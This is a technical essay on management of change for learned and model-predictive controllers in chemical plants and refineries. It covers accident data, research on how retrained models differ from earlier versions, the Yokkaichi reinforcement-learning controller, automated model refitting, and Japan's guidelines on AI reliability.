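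Deliberate changes can creep too if a plant reviews only the large ones. Suppose a plant reviews any increase of more than 5% in a furnace's firing rate, and its engineers raise the rate by 2% every quarter. No single increase needs a review. By the time the five-yearly revalidation is due, after 20 increases, the total is

1.02²⁰ − 1 ≈ 49%

If the plant instead measured every increase from the last rate it had fully reviewed, the third one would trigger a review, at 6.1%.

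Goff and Holroyd, who worked at HSE's laboratory, developed a quick screening method for finding such changes. Engineers, managers, operators and maintenance staff meet to go through a list of keywords about equipment, the process, the workforce and ageing. In one-day trials at a power station, a gas terminal and an offshore gas store, teams found problems in updating plant diagrams, a lack of rules for overriding automatic trips, and a study that had stalled because the person doing it had changed jobs. The gas terminal had recently updated its HAZOP, but the team there still found problems, including some caused by changes made to solve earlier problems. The trials showed that the method finds things people have overlooked, but they did not show whether it prevents accidents.

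HSE and the energy company E.ON have since updated the method for use across many small generating sites, as Holroyd, Chambers and colleagues (2025) describe in *Creeping Change Hazard Identification (CCHAZID) for Managing Major Accident Hazards*. The work was partly a response to the Covid-19 pandemic, when a site could lose key staff to illness or isolation and carry on producing as normal.

### What accident figures can show

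Published estimates of the share of accidents that involve a failure to manage change run from under 1% to 80%.

The study closest to learned controllers is HSE's *Out of control* (2003), because it covers only control-system failures. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) reports that the sample was 34 incidents, 12 described in detail and 22 in summary. The primary cause was an inadequate specification in 44% of them and a change after commissioning in 20%, or about seven incidents. A random sample this small would be consistent with a true share of changes after commissioning from about 10% to 37%, and HSE probably chose the incidents for their lessons rather than at random. The analysis also dates from the first edition in 1995. Inadequate specifications are relevant to MOC too, because they can let an unsuitable part pass as a replacement in kind.

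In *The Contribution of Management of Change to Process Safety Accident* (2017), Piong, Chin and colleagues examined 630 accidents from 1990 to 2015 and counted 1,633 causes. MOC accounted for 149 of these, or 9.1%, and ranked sixth, behind hazard analysis, operating procedures, employee participation, training and mechanical integrity. If each of the 149 belonged to a different accident, MOC played a part in 24% of the accidents. Nearly a third of the 149 followed a breakdown, when staff eager to resume production simplified or bypassed the review, much as at Flixborough. *Analysis of key contributors to process safety incidents* (2022) puts the MOC share at 14%. Piong and colleagues also cite an earlier study that traced 80% of all large incidents to MOC failures.

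Some of this spread comes from how investigators label failures. If a plant changes a pipe without studying the hazards, an investigator can reasonably record a failure of MOC, of hazard analysis or of both.

The lowest figure comes from the European Union's database of major accidents, where Laughland (2018), in *Practical experience with Management of Change*, found that only 4 of 891 reports explicitly identified MOC as an issue. Laughland, a consultant at ABB, found this number hard to believe and thought the reports were generally of very poor quality. Laughland also concluded that nobody had used MOC in any of the four cases, but the paper's summaries state this for only three. The fourth case was a leak from a badly tightened flange, which the summary attributes to a failure of procedures.

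US inspections provide better evidence that plants often fail to start the procedure. After the Texas City explosion, OSHA inspected refineries from 2007 to 2011 and issued 92 citations under the MOC paragraph. Laughland reports that 39 of them were for failing to establish or implement a procedure. The JRC similarly says that failure to identify a safety-relevant change is a primary cause of many accidents. In ABB's audits, Laughland repeatedly found that companies had no clear definition of a change. Staff also complained about collecting signatures from several departments when they wanted to get on with the job. However, inspectors can prove that a form is missing more easily than they can prove that a review was poor, so poor reviews may be more common than the citations suggest.

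None of these figures measures how well MOC works, because they leave out the changes that went well. Suppose a database contains ten accidents, four after reviewed changes and six after unreviewed ones (these numbers are invented). If the plants had made 900 reviewed changes and 100 unreviewed ones, the accident rates would be 0.4% and 6%, and reviews would look very effective. But the database would be the same if they had made 400 reviewed changes and 600 unreviewed ones, in which case both rates would be 1% and reviews would look useless.

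For now, the evidence for management of change (MOC) comes mostly from individual accidents in which a short calculation would have given someone a reason to stop. A plant's MOC register shows how many changes it has reviewed, but rarely how many it has not. Retraining pipelines log every new model version, reviewed or not, so a company with many learned controllers could at least count both. Those counts would not settle whether reviews prevent accidents, because staff are more likely to skip a review after a breakdown, when changes may be riskier anyway, and a plant that skips reviews may be careless in other ways.

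## Experiments on whether a retrained model is a like-for-like replacement

A retrained furnace controller has the same architecture as the old version, reads the same sensors and moves the same valve, and its test score is usually as good or slightly better. If these similarities were enough to make it a replacement in kind, the exemption in the US rule would cover it. Since at least 2016, researchers have compared old and new versions of models by running them on the same inputs and counting how often their outputs differ. Most of this work is on image classifiers, language models and simulated robots, not plant controllers.

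### Counting the differences

Churn is the share of inputs on which two versions disagree. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) shows that churn can vary widely even when both versions' accuracy is known. Suppose the old version is right on 90% of cases and the new one on 91%. If the new version keeps every right answer and corrects one more case in a hundred, churn is 1%. If it corrects all of the old version's errors but makes new ones on 9% of cases, churn is 19%. Measuring churn doesn't require knowing the right answers, so a plant could calculate it from old sensor records even if nobody knows what the best valve position would have been.

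Churn lumps repairs together with new mistakes. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate as negative flips divided by all cases. If there are only two possible answers,

change in accuracy = positive flips − negative flips

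churn = positive flips + negative flips

With more than two answers churn can be higher, because both versions may be wrong in different ways.

Suppose accuracy rises from 95% to 96% while 2% of cases flip from right to wrong. Then 3% must have flipped the other way. Over a million decisions, the counts are:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 930,000 | 20,000 | 950,000 |
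| Old version wrong | 30,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Total | 960,000 | 40,000 | 1,000,000 |

Half of the new version's errors are ones the old version did not make. A promotion gate that compares accuracy uses only each version's total number of errors, and those totals could be the same with anywhere from zero to 40,000 new errors.

The new version makes 10,000 fewer errors overall, so on these figures it does more harm than the old one only if a new error is, on average, more than 1.5 times as harmful as a repaired one. That is quite possible in a plant, because people adapt to faults they know about. Operators who have learned that a controller fires too hard during start-up will take over by hand at start-up, but they have no reason to watch for a fault that first appeared last night at low oil flow. Other software is also adapted to the old version. Yan and colleagues, who worked at Amazon,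 say that the risk of breaking such software is why companies seldom update image classifiers, despite steady improvements in the research.

### Equal scores, unequal behaviour

The simplest experiment trains the same network again on the same data and changes only the random seed, a number that usually determines the network's starting parameters and the order of the training examples. Yan and colleagues trained a small image classifier, ResNet-18, twice this way. The error rates were 30.24% and 30.29%, yet 6.44% of the test images went from right to wrong. Two copies of a larger network, ResNet-152, both had an accuracy of 78.3% but disagreed on 10.4% of images. Even when the far more accurate ResNet-152 replaced the much older AlexNet, about 3% of images went from right to wrong.

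Test images resemble training images, so these figures describe fairly ordinary conditions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, also tested unusual ones. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, although any two copies disagreed on about 16% of the images. They also ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. On heavily pixelated photographs the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

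The same team trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, using images from four types of camera. The copies' performance varied more on images from a fifth type than on the standard test. Two copies whose probability estimates were about equally reliable on the four familiar cameras differed markedly on the fifth. The test on the fifth camera used only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but the team's statistical check suggested that the small sample did not explain the extra variation.

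D'Amour and colleagues call the cause underspecification. Many different sets of parameters score about equally well on the available data, and the training procedure returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. Olsen's leaking pressure transmitters had much the same problem, since they matched the old ones on the one property that anyone had checked. For a controller trained mostly on normal running, a failed sensor or a start-up after a long shutdown could expose differences between versions that had scored equally well, as the fifth camera did.

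A retraining pipeline also changes the data. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) simulated this on nine chemistry datasets, with tasks such as predicting whether a material withstands heat. For each dataset, they trained ten models, each on a fresh random resample of the same training pool, and compared all 45 pairs. On average, two models differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the dataset, but gave different predictions on 8.0 to 21.8% of the test cases. Most of these datasets are small, with 300 to 1,300 training examples, and a plant that logs its sensors every few seconds has far more. More data would probably reduce the disagreement, though perhaps less than one would hope, as it was still 15.2% on the largest dataset, which had 4,658 examples.

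In language models, the amount of flipping depends heavily on the task. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined five real updates of openly available models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When Qwen3 replaced Qwen2.5, accuracy on 3,000 questions from a difficult multiple-choice exam rose by 2.1 points, but the new model got 365 of the 1,245 questions that the old model had answered correctly wrong, so about 428 answers must have gone from wrong to right. Sheng and Lu report the loss as 29.3% of the previously right answers. It is 12.2% of all questions, which is how Yan and colleagues count.

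Guesswork probably accounts for part of this. The old model was right on only 41.5% of the questions, and both models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. On school arithmetic problems, where the models could write out their working, the same update lost 31 of 1,196 right answers, or 2.6%. Sheng and Lu always took each model's most probable next word, so the flips did not come from random variation in the output. The models date from 2023 to 2025 and are small by current standards, so the percentages may not hold for the largest systems.

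### Learned controllers and the random seed

In reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error, the random seed can change average performance as well as individual decisions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten training runs of a simulated running robot that differed only in their seeds. When the researchers split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average results differed enough to look like those of two different algorithms.

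The differences between runs more likely come from the training process than from the simulated tasks or the evaluation. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) tested whether the tasks are so delicate that any small difference ruins the result, by replacing a growing share of a good controller's actions with random ones. Performance declined gradually, which suggests that the tasks are fairly tolerant of errors. Noise in the evaluation was also small compared with the differences between runs.

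Training with the same method can still produce models that perform very differently. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a simulated two-armed robot with one method and three seeds. The three runs' best success rates were 70.0%, 73.3% and 23.3%. The weakest run stayed below 14% until the last of its twenty rounds of training, so it might have caught up with more training.

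Results from a physical robot arm are harder to interpret. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compares several ways of training an arm to imitate human demonstrations. Using one of these methods with 100 demonstrations, a controller trained with one random seed succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, while a controller trained with a second seed succeeded in none, and in none again when retested. With 200 demonstrations, the first seed's controller succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the second seed's in 7, but the latter succeeded in only 2 of 10 when the researchers retested it six days later. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish a change in the controller from chance variation between tests.

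Liveline keeps the best-scoring of several candidates, which should reject a run as poor as Qin's third. This protects much less against a candidate that scores well but behaves differently in conditions the score doesn't cover, the problem D'Amour and colleagues found.

### Making the new version resemble the old one

Developers can reduce flips by training the new version partly on the old version's outputs. Cormier and colleagues replace each training label with a blend. Where the old version was right, the new target is

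target = α × old output + (1 − α) × right answer

and where it was wrong, the target is a weakened form of the right answer. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how closely the new version should follow the old one. With α at 0.5, churn fell in all nine of their tests, generally by about 20% and at most by 46%, and the new version lost no more than 0.4 points of accuracy. When they applied the method repeatedly, as a plant would, accuracy fell sharply once α exceeded 0.8.

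Yan and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective for departing from the old version's outputs, and make it six times as heavy on images the old version got right. For the two ResNet-18 networks, this cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% and raised the error rate only from 30.29% to 30.47%. The loss of accuracy is larger when the old version is a poor one to copy. In another test, where the old network was smaller and had been trained on half as much data, ordinary training improved accuracy by 11.5 points, but training with the penalty improved it by only 7.8. When a controller needs retraining because the furnace has changed, its old version may also be a poor one to copy.

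An ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks, reduces flips without this loss. When Yan and colleagues used 16 networks for each version, negative flips fell to 1.70% and the error rate also fell, but the system needed 16 times the computing. Averaging works here because it cancels chance differences between training runs, but it does not cancel chance features of the data if all the networks share it. Prastalo and Jablonka found that the effect of such ensembles, and of two related techniques, ranged from a 22% fall in churn to a 13% rise. When each of five networks was trained on its own resample of the data, churn fell by 40 to 54%, with five times the computing. Since a retraining pipeline brings in new data every time, their study is probably the better guide to what an ensemble would do for a plant.

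*Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) describes training two networks side by side so that each learns from the other's outputs, then putting only one into service. This reduced the difference between successive retrained versions by 35%, about as much as an ensemble of two did, and running one network takes less compute than running both.

Another approach is to keep the old version running. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg, 2023) combines the outputs of the previous and current versions. Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old language model. Only one of three trials produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, because going back also discards answers the new model had corrected. They found no warning sign that predicted flips reliably across tasks and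 updates.

When a controller is changed, it helps to preserve its good behaviour explicitly. *REDIRECT* (2026) describes correcting a robot's bad habits with a short edit instead of full retraining. The edit alone gave a success rate of 39.0%, and adding examples of the behaviour to be kept raised it to 86.0%. *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method that keeps a learned controller close to a conventional control law, which reduces the differences between training runs with different random seeds. The method needs a reasonable conventional law to start from, which a furnace that used to run on a PID controller already has.

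Counting flips in a model's answers can also miss a change for the worse. According to *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024), an update can make a model less robust on individual inputs as well as less accurate. The new version may still answer correctly on an input but be easier to mislead with a small change to it.

### What a specification would have to contain

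A replacement in kind must meet the design specification. The experiments suggest that a specification consisting of an architecture, a list of inputs and a minimum score is too weak, because models that meet it can disagree on a tenth of cases or more.

The strictest alternative is to require identical behaviour on a list of recorded cases. Li, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation*, did this for simulated humanoid robots that had to recover from pushes. They argue that ordinary retraining cannot meet this requirement, because it changes every response slightly and leaves no list of what changed. So they froze the old controller and added new recovery skills, each with a rule for when to switch on. The rule must keep the skill off in every state that occurred during a recorded success. The controller then issues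 the same command at every step of a recorded run, so the robot reaches the same next state and the whole run repeats exactly.

Across four combinations of robot and movement, the updates added 62 recoveries in 192 new test conditions and lost none of the original controller's successes in those conditions. The restriction also prevented some recoveries. Without it, Li and colleagues found that the robots recovered in 33 more of the new conditions, but failed in 11 that the restricted version handled and no longer finished 8 of the recorded successes. Exact repetition depends on a simulator that starts from the same state and responds identically each time, which a real furnace never does. The guarantee does not cover unrecorded situations, and each new success added to the list leaves less room for later improvements.

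A limit on the size of the difference is more practical. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) summarises work by Xie and colleagues, who wrote model updating as an optimisation problem in which the negative flip rate must be zero or at most a set constant. They then replaced the limit with a training penalty, which discourages negative flips but doesn't cap them, so the updated model still needs testing. For a furnace, an engineer could run both versions through a fixed set of situations and count those in which their valve positions differ by more than, say, two percentage points.

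Each situation that matters to safety needs its own limit on how often the new version can behave differently from the old one. Under a single overall limit of 1%, a new version could behave differently in every case of low oil flow and still pass if those cases made up 0.5% of the total. Where a hazard review relied on a particular response, a version that departs from it at all should not count as a replacement in kind. The comparison also has to run in a simulator, because a slightly different valve position changes the next temperature, which changes the next valve position.

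The engineer should compare each version with the reference version, the last one that went through a full hazard review. Otherwise small weekly differences could add up to a large one without any version exceeding the limit, like the 2% increases in the furnace's firing rate.

Tight limits will also reject harmless versions. Qin and colleagues tested a gate that rejected any new version whose average score over 30 trials was more than 10% below the current one's. It rejected all twelve versions they had deliberately damaged, as expected, because they had made the damage large enough to exceed the threshold. It also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged versions on average, though some of those may have been worse than the current one.

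A more basic objection is that a plant retrains its controller because the old behaviour no longer suits the equipment. With carbon building up in the furnace tubes, the right response to low flow may have changed, and a version that stays close to the old one could be the more dangerous choice. So the specification also needs absolute requirements, such as a maximum tube temperature, that both versions must meet on the furnace as it is now. With those in place, bounded differences could reasonably serve as a test for replacement in kind, provided that a version outside the bounds goes to a hazard review instead of being rejected automatically. The number of test cases needed to show that a version is within the bounds is a separate calculation, and it is large for rare situations.

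## Fixed and self-updating controllers in chemical plants

A learned controller has operated two valves on a distillation tower at a synthetic-rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, since January 2022. ENEOS Materials runs the plant, which belonged to JSR when the project began. The controls supplier Yokogawa developed the learning algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The learning Yokogawa describes takes place in a simulator, so the plant appears to run a fixed model until engineers install a new version, although Yokogawa calls the controller self-learning. Refineries have long used another kind of controller, which calculates its moves using a fitted model of the plant. Software can test that model and replace its poor parts while the plant is running.

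### The tower at Yokkaichi

The tower separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Product quality can suffer if the liquid level fluctuates. The tower runs on waste heat and steam, and because steam costs money, staff also aim to use as much waste heat as possible. Changes in the weather keep upsetting the balance. Staff had tried to automate the two valves with conventional control and failed, so operators adjusted them by hand about every 15 minutes.

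Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, explained the choice of tower in a talk covered in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026). The team looked for a process that still needed frequent manual adjustment, had useful data and offered a real gain in stability, quality or energy use. It did not want to replace controllers that already worked. The choice also meant that operators who had always moved these valves by hand could easily take over again.

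The project began in August 2020, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. Engineers built a simulator from plant data, and the controller learned in it by trial and error. They then checked the controller's moves against plant data and their own knowledge of the process. If its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear, they trained it further. Liveline's promotion gate has no such test, so a controller there can pass on its scores even if nobody can explain what it does.

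For the next six months the controller only recommended valve settings, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. Then, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, the controller operated the valves directly for 35 days, with no manual takeover and no product outside specification. Fixed rules limited its commands, and the existing alarms and interlocks (automatic devices that block or stop unsafe operation) stayed active. Operators could switch the controller off and return to conventional operation.

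The 840 hours without a takeover are weaker evidence than they sound. If takeovers happened at random, a controller that averaged one every 280 hours would have about a 5% chance of running 840 hours without any. Calling the operators a "fallback" also overstates how ready they were to intervene. One member of the production team recalls operators phoning several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. An operator who has to ask permission may lose time in an emergency, so it would help to settle in advance who may switch the controller off.

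The longer record is more convincing. In the year after the first test, the controller coped with outside temperatures that varied by about 40 °C, and it used about 40% less steam than manual control. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. By 2026 it had been in service for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, without problems that Sakura attributed to the model. These figures all come from ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa, which sells the technology and sponsored Control Global's coverage.

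### The project as a change procedure

The US rule does not apply in Japan, but the project can still be used to test how well a learned controller fits the steps of MOC. The table compares the main steps with what the two companies have published.

| MOC step | At Yokkaichi | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Technical basis | Frequent manual adjustments and possible steam savings | A written change request |
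| Design | Training in a simulator built from plant data | How closely the simulator matched the tower |
| Hazard review | Engineers checked the controller's moves and their safety | The method, and which faults they considered |
| Training | Six months of entering recommendations by hand | Practice with faults or unusual conditions |
| Authorisation | Formal adoption in March 2023 | Who approved direct control in January 2022 |
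| Restoring the old arrangement | Operators could switch the controller off | Who could decide to do so |

Companies rarely publish their change records, so the third column does not show that ENEOS Materials skipped anything. The project took the important steps in the right order, with people examining the controller before it could move a valve. This process was much closer to MOC than the retraining pipelines described earlier.

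The six months of manual entry let the plant try out the controller without giving it direct control. Ordinary MOC has no real counterpart to this, because a plant cannot try out a larger fuel valve without fitting it. But operators entered only the recommendations they accepted, so the tower never went through a long run of the controller's own moves, in which each move sets up the conditions for the next. The engineers could observe such a run only in the simulator or under direct control.

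### When the plant changes and the model does not

Soon after the 35-day test, the plant shut down for scheduled maintenance. In a press release, Yokogawa (2023) said one benefit of the controller was that the same model could stay in use after modifications made during a routine shutdown. Hiroshi Tanoguchi, a Yokogawa vice president, repeats this in Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry*. But Yokogawa's case study describes "a new version of the AI control model with even higher stability", which started in April 2022, after the shutdown.

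These accounts may be consistent if the engineers ran the old version on the modified plant before replacing it, or if "the same model" means the same design with new parameters. None of the accounts describes what the plant modified, or whether anyone tested the controller against the modified plant before switching it back on. Without those details, the claim that the model is robust is hard to assess. If the modifications barely affected the tower, keeping the same model is weak evidence of robustness. If a new version did take over in April, the version that ran for 840 hours in direct control has since been replaced.

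A change to the plant can make a controller unsafe even though nobody has touched it. The furnace with its larger fuel valve shows how. Suppose a simple controller corrects the whole temperature error in one move, based on the effect the old valve had. Let r be the effect of a given movement of the new valve, divided by the effect of the same movement of the old one. Then

error after the move = (1 − r) × error before the move

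With the old valve, r is 1 and the error disappears. If the new valve has 1.5 times the effect, a furnace that is 4 °C too cold becomes 2 °C too hot, then 1 °C too cold, and soon settles. At r = 2, the furnace swings between 4 °C too cold and 4 °C too hot indefinitely. At r = 2.5, the swings grow from 4 to 6 to 9 °C. Real controllers usually correct only part of the error at a time, so they tolerate a larger r. An engineer can calculate how large r can safely be for a PID controller and reduce its three weights. With a learned controller, someone would have to test whether scaling down its commands is enough.

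The plant's MOC procedure would cover the new valve, but the reviewers might never consider the controller, because nobody proposed to change it. A retraining pipeline might also miss the problem, because without a new model version the promotion gate has nothing to test and the version log has no entry. A rule that models must stay fixed, which some drug manufacturing regulators want, would not help.

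A change to something other than the equipment a model controls can also make the model out of date. The patent filing *Use of core process models in model predictive controller* (2005) deals with plants where a predictive controller sets the targets for many simple controllers. If a technician retunes one of the simple controllers, the predictive controller's model needs updating too. Japan's guidelines on AI in plants, discussed below, warn that removing or altering neighbouring equipment can change how sun and wind affect the equipment a model monitors.

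According to *Sustain and Improve APC Performance without Breaking the Bank* (2021), a conference paper on advanced process control, plants in extreme cases are reluctant to improve a process because doing so might upset an important controller.

A simple remedy is to add a question to the change form asking which models were fitted or trained on data from the affected equipment. To answer it, the plant would need a list of its models and the equipment each one depends on. Reviewers could then ask for a test of each identified model on the modified plant, and for a new version only if the existing one fails.

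The same question matters when a plant goes back to an earlier version. At the time of Yokogawa's case study, the team at Yokkaichi was building a new model to hold the tower's level within about 2% of its target instead of 5%. They said they could go straight back to the current model if the new one did not work. That is true as long as the tower has not changed in the meantime. After a modification, the old version is as untested on the modified tower as the version it replaces.

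### Refitting a predictive controller while it runs

Refineries and petrochemical plants have used model predictive control (MPC) for decades. At each step, the controller uses a fitted model to predict future temperatures, flows and product qualities. It works out the best steady condition within the plant's limits, then plans a series of valve moves to reach it. A little later, it takes new measurements and plans again.

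The model consists of many small sub-models, each describing how one input, such as a valve position, affects one measurement. More than 5,000 such controllers were in service worldwide, according to *Apparatus and method for model quality estimation and model adaptation* (Zheng and Zhao, 2013), a patent owned by the software company Aspen Technology. Zheng and Zhao say that performance inevitably declines as the plant changes, through causes such as equipment modifications, new operating strategies, different feedstock and worn instruments. Often only some of the sub-models are at fault, but finding and refitting them can take an experienced engineer weeks.

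Their method automates most of that work. The software first compares the plant's recent behaviour with the model's predictions. For each measurement it fits

measurement = k₁ × predicted effect of valve 1 + k₂ × predicted effect of valve 2 + … + disturbance

Each k is the ratio of a valve's real effect to its effect in the model, the same ratio as r in the furnace example. A value near 1 means the sub-model still has the right strength, while 1.5 means the valve now has one and a half times the expected effect. Estimating these few numbers takes much less data than refitting the whole model. The software combines them with other measures, including one of how the response develops over time, and grades each sub-model from good to bad, or as unknown if the data are insufficient.

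Next, the software randomly moves the valves linked to the poor sub-models up and down and refits those sub-models to the results. It needs these test signals because a well-functioning controller keeps the plant steady, and data from steady operation contain little information about what a valve does. Finally, the new sub-models are compared with the old ones, checked against historical data and loaded into the running controller. A related patent, *Model maintenance architecture for advanced process control*, adds a step to decide whether to refit some sub-models or the whole model.

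The tests disturb the plant. Zhu and Patwardhan, in *Towards a Low Cost and High Performance MPC*, say that in their experience a normal test increases the variation in the plant's outputs by 200%. They propose a gentler check first, using three small waves of different frequencies to find out whether the model is wrong enough to justify a full test. In a simulation, this check increased the variation by only 22%. It compares the plant's response with the model's at each frequency and combines the errors with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. In the simulated case, the errors were 15%, 65% and 320%, for a combined error of 96%, well above the suggested alarm level of 50%.

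Zheng and Zhao keep the plant within its normal operating limits throughout. Even so, a program that deliberately disturbs a furnace already running close to a limit seems to warrant a hazard review separate from any review of the model it produces. One review could cover all later tests if it set the largest permitted movement of each valve and the conditions under which testing must stop.

Zhu and Patwardhan report a full-scale case from Saudi Aramco's Ras Tanura refinery, where a predictive controller had run a crude-oil distillation unit for almost five years. It adjusted 18 inputs to control 35 measurements. Modifications to the unit had made the controller's model inaccurate, as in the example of the larger fuel valve. Engineers estimated that conventional testing, with the controller off, would take two to three weeks. Automated tests with the controller still running took four and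 a half days.

Even then, only about half of the 169 sub-models had one of the top two grades by the fourth day. Site engineers went over the results daily, adjusted the size of the test movements, and reviewed the new models thoroughly before using them. The tests also showed that some of the existing sub-models were uncertain, which nobody could have known before because the refinery had no firm measure of their quality.

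The two authors want to automate the whole sequence so that operators without special training can run it. Their software would detect a decline, start the tests and replace poor sub-models one by one until none remained. An engineer would first fill in a table showing whether each valve should raise a given measurement, lower it or have no effect on it. The software would accept a new sub-model if its grade was at least marginal and its direction matched the table. Comparing directions would catch a sub-model in which opening the fuel valve cools the furnace, but not one that gets the size of the effect badly wrong. When they wrote, they had tried the control and testing parts on a chemical unit, but were still developing the part that decides when to start.

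They also describe a way to limit what updates itself. In their experience, the effect of valves on a continuous process stays much the same for long periods, while outside disturbances often change character. They therefore keep the model of the process fixed and let software continuously update a separate model of the disturbances, without test signals. In a simulation of a refinery switching between crude oils, this halved the largest deviations. The advantage for MOC is that the process model stays as the engineers reviewed it. However, updates to the disturbance model still change the controller's moves, and Zhu and Patwardhan list proving that the arrangement is stable as one of the problems left to solve.

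### Who approves a replacement model

By 2015, most commercial packages could load new models into a running controller automatically, according to *Model Predictive Control in Industry* by Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues. The group includes engineers from Honeywell, which sells such packages, and from Saudi Aramco, which had over 100 predictive controllers at 20 facilities. But they want an engineer to examine closely any new model that could strongly affect control, and to find out what change in the plant made it necessary. They argue that an engineer who does not know this will struggle to support the controller afterwards. They also see less need for fast automatic updates in chemical plants, because most chemical processes change slowly.

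The search for a cause is the part of their advice closest to a hazard review. If a valve's effect has fallen by a third, the valve may be sticking or a heat exchanger may be fouled. Refitting the model would restore the controller's performance but hide a fault that needs repair. An automatic pipeline can hide faults in the same way, because a change in the data triggers retraining.

Predictive controllers are also easier to review than neural networks. Forbes and colleagues say that many engineers deliberately use simple sub-models with three numbers: how much the measurement changes, how long it takes to start changing, and how quickly it then responds. Someone who knows the plant can judge whether each number is plausible, even without being a control expert. The resulting model is slightly less accurate.

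The published accounts do not show whether plants put these replacements through MOC. At Ras Tanura, engineers reviewed the new models, but Zhu and Patwardhan do not mention a change request or a hazard review. Forbes and colleagues describe a company-wide system at Saudi Aramco for monitoring controllers and recommend documented procedures and agreed responsibilities, but they do not connect replacing a model to MOC. The engineers who maintain these controllers may well regard refitting as maintenance, like recalibrating an instrument.

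A plant could defend that view with Marsh's exemption for control-system changes "within defined parameters". The phrase is ambiguous for a fitted model, because the numbers that refitting changes are also called parameters. If "defined" means only that the software lists them, every new model qualifies. A more sensible reading is that someone has set limits on how far the controller may change. For example, a plant might exempt a replacement only if every k stays between 0.8 and 1.25 relative to the reference version, no effect changes direction and no valve gains a link to a new measurement. The Ras Tanura update found several new relationships, so it would have needed a full review under these limits.

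Limits on individual sub-models are not enough, however. Suppose two valves affect two temperatures. Each valve raises its own temperature by 1 °C per unit of movement and the other by 0.9 °C. To raise the first temperature by 1 °C without changing the second, the controller has to solve

u₁ + 0.9u₂ = 1 and 0.9u₁ + u₂ = 0

which gives u₁ ≈ 5.3 and u₂ ≈ −4.7. If refitting changes both values of 0.9 to 0.95, an increase of less than 6%, the answers become about 10.3 and −9.7. The valve moves have nearly doubled, although each sub-model has hardly changed. Real controllers penalise or limit large moves, which softens the effect, but the example shows why a plant should also compare the commands that the old and new versions give in the same situations.

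### Japan's guidelines on updating a model

Japan's *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021) give official advice specifically on AI in petroleum and chemical plants. They come from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, which consists of the industry and labour ministries and the national fire agency. The guidelines are not binding. In its 2021 notice of their revision, the fire agency told local authorities that it was issuing them as advice.

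A plant first states what the whole system must achieve, then what the model must do to help achieve it. It next sets the required levels of safety and performance, which determine how strict the requirements for data, testing and operation are. The safety level depends on how much harm a wrong output could do, whether a person can prevent that harm and whether separate safeguards exist. Four standard safety integrity levels rate how dependably safety functions work. The Liaison Council does not allow a learned component to perform a safety function above the lowest level, so other equipment must perform those functions.

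The plant should decide in advance either how often it will update the model or what will trigger an update. It should also decide in advance how it will test the new version and what criteria it will use to accept or reject that version. This prevents engineers from choosing the criteria after seeing the results. The ministries let the plant choose the criteria, so a single average score might satisfy this item, though other parts of the guidelines ask for tests across varied operating conditions.

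The advice on plant changes is firmer. A plant should update a model used to optimise operation whenever equipment or operating procedures change. If a model looks for early signs of faults, the plant should check its accuracy and retune it after every large repair. On a strict reading, keeping the same model at Yokkaichi after modifications would have gone against the first recommendation, while the new version of April 2022 would have followed it. Updating after every change may be excessive, since retraining can introduce new errors and a test might show that the old version still works.

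Other items apply specifically to learned controllers. The ministries require plants to test reinforcement learning controllers before operation begins, which rules out putting them into service untested and letting them improve as they run. They expect plants to verify any simulator used to produce the data. They also suggest limiting the range of the model's outputs, because a system that pushes conditions to the limit in search of the best result may become unstable.

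The guidelines do not replace MOC. They deal with harm from a model's wrong outputs, and a footnote says that even if the model proves reliable, plants still need change management for the effects of changes to facilities, systems and procedures. The first improvement to the second edition listed in the Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* is a clearer account of how the assessment relates to HAZOP and similar reviews.

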